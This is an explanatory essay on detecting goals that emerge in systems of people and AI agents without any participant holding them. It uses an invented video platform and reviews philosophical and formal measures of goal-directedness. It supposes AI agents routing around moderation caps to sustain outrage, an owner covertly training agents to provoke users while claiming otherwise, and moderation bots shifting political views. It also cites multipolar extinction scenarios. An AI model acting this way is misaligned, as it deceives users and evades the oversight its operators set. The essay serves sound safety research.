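# Detecting goals of human-AI systems that no participant holds

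## What is a goal that no participant holds?

A sociotechnical system, such as a hospital, stock exchange or social media platform, consists of people, organisations and machines whose behaviour depends on one another. A participant is any person, firm, algorithm or AI agent in the system that could have goals. Participants' goals explain much of what the system does, but sometimes the whole system seems to move steadily towards an outcome that no participant wants or chose. A *group-level goal* is a goal that helps predict what the whole system does and that no participant holds. Whether systems of humans and AI have such goals, and how an observer could tell, are open questions in AI safety.

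The usual example is a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that mound-building may be an unreasonable goal to ascribe to one termite, even though ascribing it to the colony predicts the colony's behaviour very well. They also imagine a software case in which moderation bots on a social network gradually shift users' political views, although the programmers set each bot only to increase engagement or to filter out unwelcome content. In February 2025 they knew of no real case among advanced AI agents. The closest example they could cite was a swarm of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central coordination.

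### An invented platform

On a hypothetical video platform, a ranking algorithm decides which video each user sees next. The company's engineers train it on watch time, the minutes that users spend watching. AI agents write and post most of the videos, and their owners instruct them to collect views. Users watch and comment. The company sells advertisers space beside the videos.

Over a year, outrage videos (those that make viewers angry at somebody) rise from 10 to 30 per cent of all viewing. Users say in surveys that they want less of this, advertisers complain, and the company has publicly promised to bring the figure down. Neither the agents' instructions nor the ranking algorithm's training objective mentions outrage. The platform may seem to "want" outrage, but it is hard to find out whether that could ever be literally true.

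### Policies, utility functions and causes

A *policy* gives the probability that a system will take each action in each situation. For example, the ranking algorithm's policy might give a 20 per cent chance of showing a cooking video to a certain user at nine in the evening. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

Suppose the ranking algorithm's utility is the number of minutes watched. A calm video is certain to hold a user for four minutes. An angry one will hold the same user for ten minutes half the time and otherwise not at all. The expected utilities are 4 for the calm video and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for the angry one, so an algorithm that maximises expected utility shows the angry video, even though its utility function doesn't refer to anger. The utility function also lets us predict choices in situations that haven't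 come up yet. For example, if calm videos improve until they hold the user for six minutes, the algorithm will show them instead.

A *causal model* describes which parts of a system affect which others. Researchers usually draw these effects as arrows, which here run from the algorithm's choices to what users watch, and from what users watch to what the agents make next. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part, made to see what else changes. Records alone can mislead, because outrage and long sessions may go together either because outrage keeps people watching or because people with a free evening watch more of everything, including outrage. Showing fewer outrage videos to a random selection of users would distinguish between these explanations.

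In a *feedback loop*, a system's output changes the data or conditions that it later responds to. The algorithm shows an outrage video and users watch it to the end. The agents, which have access to the view counts, make more outrage videos, and the engineers retrain the algorithm on viewing records that now contain a larger share of them. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) defines feedback as information about the results of a system's actions that can serve as a basis for improvement or stability. Feedback can also drive runaway growth, so finding a loop does not by itself show that anything has a goal.

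### The intentional stance

The most widely used account of when something has a goal comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the *intentional stance*, a strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The observer can instead take the physical stance and predict from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, as when somebody expects an alarm clock to ring at seven.

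The physical stance is enough to predict that a stone released from the hand will fall (Dennett, 2007, *Intentional Systems Theory*). Assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground would not improve the prediction.

A thermostat is a borderline case. We can correctly predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer who understands the mechanism can predict this without attributing beliefs to it. Dennett grants the device about half a dozen beliefs and notes that they are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

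A chess-playing computer is easier to predict by assuming it has a goal than by working through its physics. Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* calls predicting its moves physically a pointless and herculean labour. A human opponent who assumes that the computer is trying to win can predict them far better, because perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

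If goals are this easy to attribute, everything might have one. Dennett raises this problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern is a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. "The platform wants outrage" is equally worthless if it only redescribes the rising curve. The claim is useful only if it predicts something the observer did not already know.

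Another worry is that such goals might exist only in the observer's mind. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street particle by particle, without using beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern, because countless different finger movements and sounds could have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. Similarly, many different combinations of uploads, rankings and clicks on a platform could produce the same amount of outrage. Hammond and colleagues adopt Dennett's standard and ascribe goals only where doing so helps with prediction.

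*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It says a system has "functional agency" if it produces actions directed at an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify, because its rule is fixed. Adaptation is the most useful condition for an outsider, who can test it without opening the system up, by changing which actions lead to which outcomes and observing how the system responds.

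### Four explanations of one curve

The platform's rising curve could be a *side effect*, an outcome that the system produces but does not adjust its behaviour to bring about. A car warms the street it drives along, but it does not drive faster when the street is cold. Similarly, the ranking algorithm may only be increasing watch time, and angry videos happen to keep people watching.

An apparent goal that no participant holds could be an *equilibrium*. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and gravity and the shape of the bowl fully explain why. Similarly, the share of outrage in users' viewing might climb to 30 per cent and stay there because users tire of outrage above that level and miss it below.

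One participant may have a *hidden aim*. For example, the owner of several thousand of the AI agents might sell something that angry people buy, and might have trained the agents to provoke people while telling everyone that the agents only collect views.

The platform may instead have a *group-level goal*. In that case, the participants jointly respond to obstacles in ways that keep outrage high, even though each is pursuing something else.

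Watching the curve for longer will not settle the matter, since all four explanations fit it. They come apart when somebody disturbs the platform.

| Explanation | Delete half the outrage videos, once | Cap how often the algorithm shows them | Replace one participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | New ones arrive at the old pace, with no catching up | Outrage falls and nothing makes up for it | Outrage falls if that participant was the cause |
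| Equilibrium | Outrage returns to its old level | Outrage settles at a new level | The level may shift |
| Hidden aim | Outrage returns | Outrage returns by another route, through one participant's efforts | The pattern ends, if it was the right participant |
| Group-level goal | Outrage returns | Outrage returns by another route, through changes in what several participants do | The pattern persists, whichever one it was |

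The cap is the most informative of these disturbances, and the idea behind it is old. In *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo's end is fixed and he can vary his path without limit, whereas the filings reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block their fixed path.

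The essay *The ground of optimization* describes a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom even after somebody moves it, but a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier.

If the company halved the number of outrage videos that the algorithm may recommend, people might within a few weeks be spending as much of their time on outrage as before, though by another route. The agents would be posting mild videos under infuriating titles, quarrels would fill the comment sections, and users would be passing clips to one another in private messages. An observer who had ascribed a goal to the platform could have predicted this recovery without knowing the route, while one who had thought of the platform as a ball in a bowl would have expected the time spent on outrage to stay lower.

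A system can pass this test without anything like a mind. James reports that a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and that if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose. James declined to say whether they were justified. Group-level goals can be identified without settling this dispute, because the definition requires successful prediction, not consciousness.

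The line between an equilibrium and a goal is less sharp than the table suggests. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge gives it. The ball in the valley qualifies weakly, because it withstands few kinds of disturbance, and the ball with its robot qualifies more strongly. This definition seems right, and it implies that a careful finding about a platform would list which obstacles the system got round and which stopped it, since a simple yes or no would not be very informative.

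A harder problem is that the system may be working around obstacles to reach a different goal. The ranking algorithm maximizes watch time. If outrage is the easiest way to increase watch time, the system will replace each blocked route to outrage with another, and outrage will look like the goal when it is only the means. One test is to supply calm videos that hold users just as long. If outrage then dwindles while watch time stays up, the platform was pursuing watch time, a goal that one participant openly has. If outrage recovers even when that reduces watch time, the case for a group-level goal becomes much stronger.

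Replacing participants can mislead too. The essay borrows an example from Daniel Filan, who asked whether a person's liver is working to make money, given that the person would stop earning without it. The liver is necessary for earning money but doesn't have that goal. Similarly, switching off the ranking algorithm might end the outrage, but this wouldn't show that the algorithm ever sought it. There may also be no single part that steers the system. A tree grows towards its full size and sprouts a new trunk if somebody fells it at the base, yet no single part of it directs its growth.

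### Two claims, and what they matter for

Anyone who reports a group-level goal claims both that the group as a whole pursues the goal and that no participant holds it. The first claim may be wrong because the outcome is only a side effect or an equilibrium, and the second may be wrong because a participant secretly holds the goal.

The claim that the whole system has a goal and the claim that no participant holds it need separate evidence. An experiment might show that the platform gets round every obstacle to spreading outrage, but only because a resourceful owner of agents wants it to. The platform may also have no goal at all, even if a search of every participant's objectives finds no interest in outrage. Testing the first claim requires a measure of how well a supposed goal predicts the system's behaviour. Researchers have formal proposals for such a measure, but philosophers still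 dispute whether a group can have a goal that its members lack. The second claim is hard to prove because it is a negative claim about parties who may conceal their objectives or not know them.

Such goals matter for safety because developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers still do this even though the systems will soon interact, and that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals that can't be ascribed to any single agent. Miehling and colleagues likewise argue that focusing on individual models leads the field to underestimate the capabilities and risks of agentic AI. Engineers of safety-critical systems reached a similar view earlier. Dobbe and colleagues, drawing on Leveson and Moses, treat safety as a property that arises from interactions among components, including people, procedures and infrastructure.

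An auditor of the invented platform could confirm that the ranking algorithm estimates watch time accurately, that every agent refuses to post threats, and that each video complies with the company's rules. Even if every component passed, users would still spend 30 per cent of their viewing time on videos that make them angry.

The same audit would also miss an ordinary side effect, so testing components separately would be inadequate even if group-level goals did not exist. But a group-level goal changes the remedy. The company can remove the cause of a side effect, change the conditions that fix the level of an equilibrium, or find the participant responsible for a hidden aim. If the platform had a group-level goal, all of these repairs could fail, even ones that had worked well in a short trial, because outrage would return through a channel that nobody had thought to watch. The company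 would have to keep measuring outrage itself, in titles, comments and private messages as well as in recommended videos, long after each repair appeared to have succeeded.

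## Can a group have a goal that its members lack?

People say that a court found somebody liable or that a company plans a takeover, but they seldom ask whether a court or a company can have beliefs and plans. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such talk can be literally true. Their argument starts from three conditions for agency, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs; it has motivational states, such as desires or preferences; and it can process both and act on them. Anything that meets all three conditions is an agent, whatever its parts are. List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can meet them.

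A voting problem called the *discursive dilemma* shows why a group's beliefs and desires cannot always be those that most of its members share. Suppose three trustees of a charity are deciding whether it should build a school. They agree that it should if, and only if, the district needs a school and the charity can afford one.

| | The district needs a school | The charity can afford one | The charity should build |
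|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every combination of consistent individual views. To guarantee consistency, a group must give up one of these requirements. The trustees could vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, but the charity would then set out to build a school that two of the three oppose.

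With a third condition, the last trustee who supported building no longer does. Suppose the trustees also require that nobody else is about to build a school in the district. Ben and Carol believe that nobody is, and Ann disagrees. Each of the three conditions now has two votes out of three, but each trustee rejects one of them, so none thinks the charity should build. If they have agreed to be bound by the votes on the conditions, the charity will still build. The goal also helps us predict what the charity will do. If the seller of the first site backs out, we can expect the charity to look for another.

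After the vote, the trustees may work towards the school as part of their duties, and in that sense they come to hold the goal. But they hold it because the charity does, which is the reverse of what the sceptic supposed.

The charity manages this because somebody designed its procedures to keep it coherent. It has minutes, a rule that connects premises to conclusions, and people whose job is to notice contradictions. The invented video platform has no procedure that turns what its algorithm, agents and users do into a joint judgement or detects a conflict among them. The company that owns the platform may well be a group agent, but its declared aim is to reduce outrage. List and Pettit's three conditions don't mention design, so an unplanned group could in principle meet them, but it would need some means other than voting.

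### Groups that nobody designed

Sociologists have long explained customs by effects that nobody planned. Robert Merton distinguished *manifest functions*, the consequences that participants intend and recognise, from *latent functions*, which they neither intend nor recognise. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) recounts his example of the Hopi, a Native American people whose ceremonies have the manifest function of bringing rain. The ceremonies cannot bring rain, so Merton explained their persistence by their latent function of strengthening ties within the group.

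Almost any custom benefits somebody, so explanations of this kind come cheap. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster laid down five conditions. A pattern of behaviour X is explained by its function F for a group Z if and only if:

1. F is an effect of X.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The actors who produce X do not intend F.
4. The actors in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

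On the video platform, let X be the agents' habit of posting outrage videos, F the extra visits from users who return to continue their arguments, and Z the company, which sells advertising on every visit. An experiment could establish the first condition. The second holds as long as the extra visits earn more than the advertisers' complaints cost. The third holds because the agents' owners asked only for views. The fourth holds until an analyst at the company works out why users keep returning. The fifth holds because the extra visits add to the watch time on which the engineers retrain the ranking algorithm, which sustains the loop that keeps the agents posting outrage videos.

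If the company reads the analyst's memo and does nothing, the loop runs exactly as before, but the explanation no longer meets Elster's fourth condition, that participants don't recognize the effect. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this condition and the third, that participants don't intend the effect, an enormous mistake. They argue that hardly any recurrent effect escapes everybody's notice, and that the two conditions protect a claim from refutation, since its defender can always allege an agenda that people keep secret, even from themselves. They are right about explanation in general, but a claim about a group-level goal still needs something like the third condition, because by definition no participant holds such a goal. It doesn't need the fourth, since the analyst can know about an effect without aiming at it.

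The fifth condition matters most, and Elster's chief complaint about functional explanations was that their proponents assert the loop without demonstrating it. But even a demonstrated loop would not show that the platform seeks outrage. In Elster's scheme, the effect most resembles an aim. Here the effect is the return visits, and the outrage videos are only a means to it. The loop might also be fragile, so that a cap on outrage videos would make it wind down.

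Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa therefore treat goal-directed processes separately. Like James, they look for behaviour that gets round obstacles. A feedback loop that can do this needs at least three components: a built-in goal, a monitor that compares a signal from the environment with that goal, and an effector that acts to close the gap. In a central heating system, these are the temperature setting, the thermostat's sensor and the boiler. On the video platform, view counts monitor views. Only the company's survey monitors outrage, and the company uses it to reduce outrage. Anyone who thinks the platform steers towards outrage ought to be able to say what monitors outrage, even if many participants each do a little of the monitoring.

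### Cohen and Elster on missing mechanisms

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought an investigator could claim that an effect explains its cause without first finding the loop. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he defended Marx's central claims as functional explanations, in which something comes about because it would have a certain effect. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flight easier, and naturalists had good reason to believe this before Darwin explained how it could have come about. Similarly, suppose that in one industry after another, factories grow wherever larger factories would be cheaper to run. An observer could reasonably conclude that they grow because growth cuts costs, before finding out whether the owners planned it or competition ruined the smaller firms.

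Elster replied that the regularity might hold for some other reason, and that only knowledge of the mechanism can rule this out. A third factor might produce both the behaviour and the conditions in which it has its effect. For example, outrage might rise on exactly those platforms where it would bring users back, but only because the platforms' countries are holding elections, which give people more to be angry about and also make them readier to return to a quarrel. Elster also complained about time scales. When a government acted against the interests of capitalists, some Marxists replied that it was serving those interests in the long term, so no government action could count against the theory. Explaining a fall in outrage as the platform's long-term strategy for producing more of it would have the same flaw.

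Cohen seems right that a regularity can be good evidence before anyone knows the mechanism, and experiments make the case stronger than it was for Marx. Suppose the company stopped outrage from bringing users back in some randomly chosen communities. If outrage then fell only there, elections could not explain the drop. But Elster's demand for a mechanism still applies to the claim that no participant holds the goal. Cohen's factories grow the same way whether or not their owners intend it, so the regularity cannot show whether anyone planned the growth.

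### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

In the 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, the British management consultant Stafford Beer argued that the purpose of a system is what it does, and that there is no point in claiming that its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. One example is a car company that moved spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company could describe this as a system for keeping little capital tied up in stock. Beer, who was waiting for a repair, saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts. Beer granted that such examples might be absurd and concluded that the observer imputes a purpose to a system. Beer's argument gives us good reason to distrust official statements of purpose, but it gives us no way to choose between two observers who disagree.

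Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025) offers a way to choose between candidate purposes. A cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients would probably adopt a cheap and easy way of curing more. It would also dismiss anyone who, seeing it on course to cure 70 per cent, proposed getting one of its doctors to start drinking again. "Cure as many as possible" predicts both reactions, while "cure two-thirds" predicts that the hospital would welcome the proposal. A system can also have a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out, but an observer who assumes that it is trying to will predict its behaviour far better than one who doesn't. This is Dennett's standard applied to organisations. Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) does not meet that standard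 well, because it counts every side effect as a purpose and excludes whatever the system tries and fails to do.

Some of Alexander's readers defended a weaker version. Aashish Reddy argues in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* that looking at behaviour is often a useful heuristic. Reddy's example, which Alexander reprints, is a civil service that claims to deliver rapid change but rewards caution. Alexander answers that it is enough to say the goal is change and bad incentives prevent it.

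Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested asking whether the system would switch if it could do the good without the bad. The hospital plainly would. Alexander found this interesting but saw a difficulty. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, and the board, staff and donors would agree to this but the chief executive would not, it is unclear what "the charity would switch" means. Polling a platform's participants raises the same difficulty, but the test with calm videos avoids it because somebody supplies the alternative and records what happens.

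Jared Peterson gave the most relevant answer, citing the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that observers should deduce a system's purpose from its behaviour and disregard its stated goals. Peterson added that some systems adapt when people resist them and continue towards ends that nobody intended. Alexander agreed that this made sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it. When another reader brought up systems whose participants all dislike the result, Alexander called the subject useful but doubted that "purpose", or even "system", was the right word.

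Alexander's example of homelessness in San Francisco gives a reason for the doubt. Some groups there build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Both do what they claim, their efforts partly cancel out, and homelessness continues. Treating them as one system that aims to preserve homelessness would make the situation harder to understand. Outrage could hold steady at 30 per cent of viewing for the same reason, with the agents pushing it up and the company's moderators pushing it down. An investigator would need to rule out such a stalemate before concluding that the system has a goal.

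### What alignment researchers have made of the idea

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single human or machine agency is the cause. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that does not depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that the structure of the market and roles such as producer and consumer account for such processes better than any particular firm's conduct does.

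In some of Critch's stories, competitive pressure to produce leads automated companies to trade with one another and need less and less from anyone else. One can ask when a company that truly served its shareholders would start to act against them, so the stories may still depend on failures inside individual firms. A group can also persist while its members are replaced without having a goal, as a traffic jam does when it lasts all morning while every car in it changes.

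In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit considers agents made up of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from agents that just happen to be together, and in practice falls back on Dennett's intentional stance. Kulveit thinks we still need a mathematical theory with three features. It would describe the whole and its parts as objects of the same type, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. It would also represent beliefs and goals, and allow for real conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.

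A review published beneath Kulveit's post sketches a very simple model in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utility function would make it the single best one available. Two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing can be the best choice for a player who wants to match the other and believes that the other will counter any fixed choice. If we treat the pair as one agent, two tosses produce each of the four possible results with probability 1/4, so their expected utility is the average of the four utilities. That average can't exceed the highest of the four, which the pair could have obtained by choosing that result directly. No utility function therefore makes the double toss the pair's single best choice, so the pair lacks intent even though both players have it. If both players choose heads, the pair does have intent, because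 a utility function that values two heads above everything else makes that its single best choice.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between emergent capabilities and emergent goals, either of which a group might have when its members don't. An *emergent capability* is something that the group can do but no member can. For example, three narrow AI systems that respectively plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. An *emergent goal* is an objective that usefully models what the group pursues, regardless of the group's ability. In their termite example, the capability is the colony's skill at building mounds and the goal is the mound. Their moderation bots illustrate an emergent goal, because the danger lies in the direction of the bots' combined influence, which a safety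 test that looks only for new abilities could miss.

They also describe a group's objectives as supervening on those of its members, which is too strong if it means, as it normally would, that the group's objectives cannot change unless the members' do. A group's goals also depend on how its members are connected. If the three trustees voted directly on whether to build, the charity would drop the school even though nobody's opinion had changed. An auditor who knew the objective of every participant on a platform would therefore still not know whether the platform had a goal of its own.

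### The individualist objection

Many social scientists would call all such talk shorthand for claims about individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* credits Max Weber with the doctrine that social phenomena must be explained through the actions of individuals, and those actions through the intentional states that motivate them. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, who defend several kinds of functional explanation, argue that individual capitalists have goals but capitalism does not, because it is the environment in which they compete and which bankrupts those who fail to pursue profit. The video platform could also be an environment of this kind, since it rewards agents that provoke people while the others lose views. If we count algorithms and AI agents among the individuals, their goals and rewards might explain the whole curve.

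The best reply does not claim that a group contains anything besides its members and the relations between them. In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright agree that a social theory should explain how individuals bring about the effects it describes. But they reject reducing social explanations to facts about individuals, because many different combinations of individuals can make up the same social fact. Three new trustees with quite different opinions could produce the same majorities on the same conditions, and the charity would go on building. Even a complete and true account of Ann, Ben and Carol would give us no reason to expect this.

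An individualist can answer that the voting rule is a fact about how individuals behave, and that a good enough individual-level account would include it. Much of the dispute is then about words. Pettit calls belief in group agents "redundant realism" if we could already express everything it adds by talking about individuals.

The two accounts still differ in what they let an observer predict. Each time the company blocks one route to outrage, an individualist who knows what every participant wants and is rewarded for has to work out the next route separately, while an observer who has correctly identified a group-level goal does not. If this observer predicts no better than the individualist over a series of such changes, then "the platform wants outrage" is only shorthand, as the individualist says.

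## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour?

Researchers usually test whether ascribing a goal improves an observer's predictions by scoring them with logarithms. An observer who gave probability *p* to the event that happened scores ln *p*, the natural logarithm of *p*, and the scores for successive events add up. A perfect prediction scores zero, and worse ones score below it. Suppose the ranking algorithm on the invented platform must choose between showing a user a calm video and an angry one, and it shows the angry one. An observer who thought this 90 per cent likely scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. One who thought the two equally likely scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats make one bit.

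Two formal methods use such scores to test whether a single system has a goal. Both start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a thing when that helps us predict its behaviour. The older method requires the goal to predict behaviour better than mechanical rules do, and the newer one requires it to predict behaviour better than chance.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses four steps to compare two kinds of explanation for what a system does. One treats the system as a *device*, which follows a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs. The other treats it as an *agent*, which chooses the outputs that best serve some goal.

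1. List the devices that the system might be, and work out how probable each one makes the observed behaviour. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, is the likelihood of the behaviour if the system is a device.
2. List the goals that the system might have, and work out the best actions for each goal in every situation. Assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a different one otherwise. Averaging over the goals, and over all values of ε, gives the likelihood of the behaviour if the system is an agent.
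3. Give the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities of one half.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. The equal priors cancel, so the probability that the system is an agent is the agent likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods.

The averaging penalises flexible sets of rules. A set that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability over almost every behaviour, so it gives little to the one that occurred.

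Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a small maze of squares in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. The four possible goals are a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. A device's move depends only on what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10^14 fixed rules. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves and computed how well each hypothesis predicted its path. The table gives the scores as penalties, without their minus signs, so lower is better.

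| Path of the triangle | Penalty as device | Penalty as agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
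| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the penalties differ by 6.85 nats, so the path is about 940 times (e^6.85) as probable for an agent as for a device. This makes the probability of an agent 99.9 per cent. The detour to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but an agent is still the more probable explanation because that balloon is hard to reach at all. The method can therefore recognise a goal even when a system pursues it inefficiently.

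The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that switch goals. Otherwise, the agent explanation's penalty was 92.1, which was higher than the device explanation's. An observer can miss a goal by having too narrow an idea of how a system might pursue one.

The method assumes that one of the two hypotheses must be right, and the random path shows why this is a weakness. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have produced a penalty of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, lower than that of either explanation, yet the method gave a 92 per cent probability of a device. In the same way, a high probability of an agent may only mean that the observer had a poor list of devices.

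An agent in this sense need not plan. The policy network of the go-playing program AlphaGo plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, but the goal description, "it wants to win at go", is short. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

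The choice of devices also matters in principle. If the list contained every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, some of those programs would plan towards goals. Any agent could then be described as a device, with a fixed penalty equal to the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take long to run, which sharpens the distinction between agents and devices.

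### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts a system's choices. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

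The utility function alone doesn't tell us what to expect, because a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most of it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its degree of success. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), depends on whichever of these policies best predicts the real one:

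MEG(π) = max over π\* of E[ Σ ( ln π\*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and π\* is any of the maximally random policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each decision, the system observes s and chooses d from n options. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Subtracting ln(1/n) removes the score of random guessing.

For a single decision, the maximally random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably the system acts on its goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best option. For the mouse, the two options have weights e^β and e^−β. Their ratio must be 0.8/0.2 = 4 to match the real mouse's behaviour, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2.

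This policy predicts the mouse's moves with an average score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the MEG score unchanged, which is desirable because the scale of utility is arbitrary. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions because MEG measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides, and many choices that each weakly favour a goal can provide more evidence than one choice that strongly favours it.

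### When the observer has no particular goal in mind

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that might be trying to influence a user's preferences in some unknown direction. The observer names the variables that the goal might concern, such as the user's political opinions, and a computer searches for the utility function over those variables that gives the highest score. For the mouse there are only three to try: it may prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. For richer variables, a neural network represents the utility function, and the computer adjusts it step by step. This search can stop at a function that isn't the best, so the score it finds is a lower bound on the highest possible score.

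Their theorem on *pseudo-terminal goals* applies when a system's decisions affect a distant outcome T only through some nearer variables S. In that case, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. The proof gives each value of S a utility equal to the average utility of the T that follows from it. Every policy then has the same average utility over S as over T, so a goal over S predicts any behaviour that the goal over T predicts. For example, a system that is working towards an outcome next week must also look goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow.

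This helps an investigator, who doesn't have to wait for the distant outcome, but it also means the score can't distinguish means from ends. If the ranking algorithm affected the company's income only through watch time, it would score at least as high for watch time as for income, whichever it was built to increase.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal square in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. It earns 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 in a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. Wind carries it an extra square up with probability 0.3.

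In one experiment, the agent made a growing share of its moves at random. When one move in ten was random, the score was 2.4 for the environment's actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the search found. At five in ten the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at nine in ten both were below 0.1. Scores should fall as behaviour becomes more random, but the actual reward scored far below the best utility function even at one in ten. This is probably because slips beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, and the method then matches the agent with a far less capable policy that earns equally little. A low score for a goal is therefore weak evidence that the system isn't pursuing it.

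In the other experiment the agent played optimally while the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
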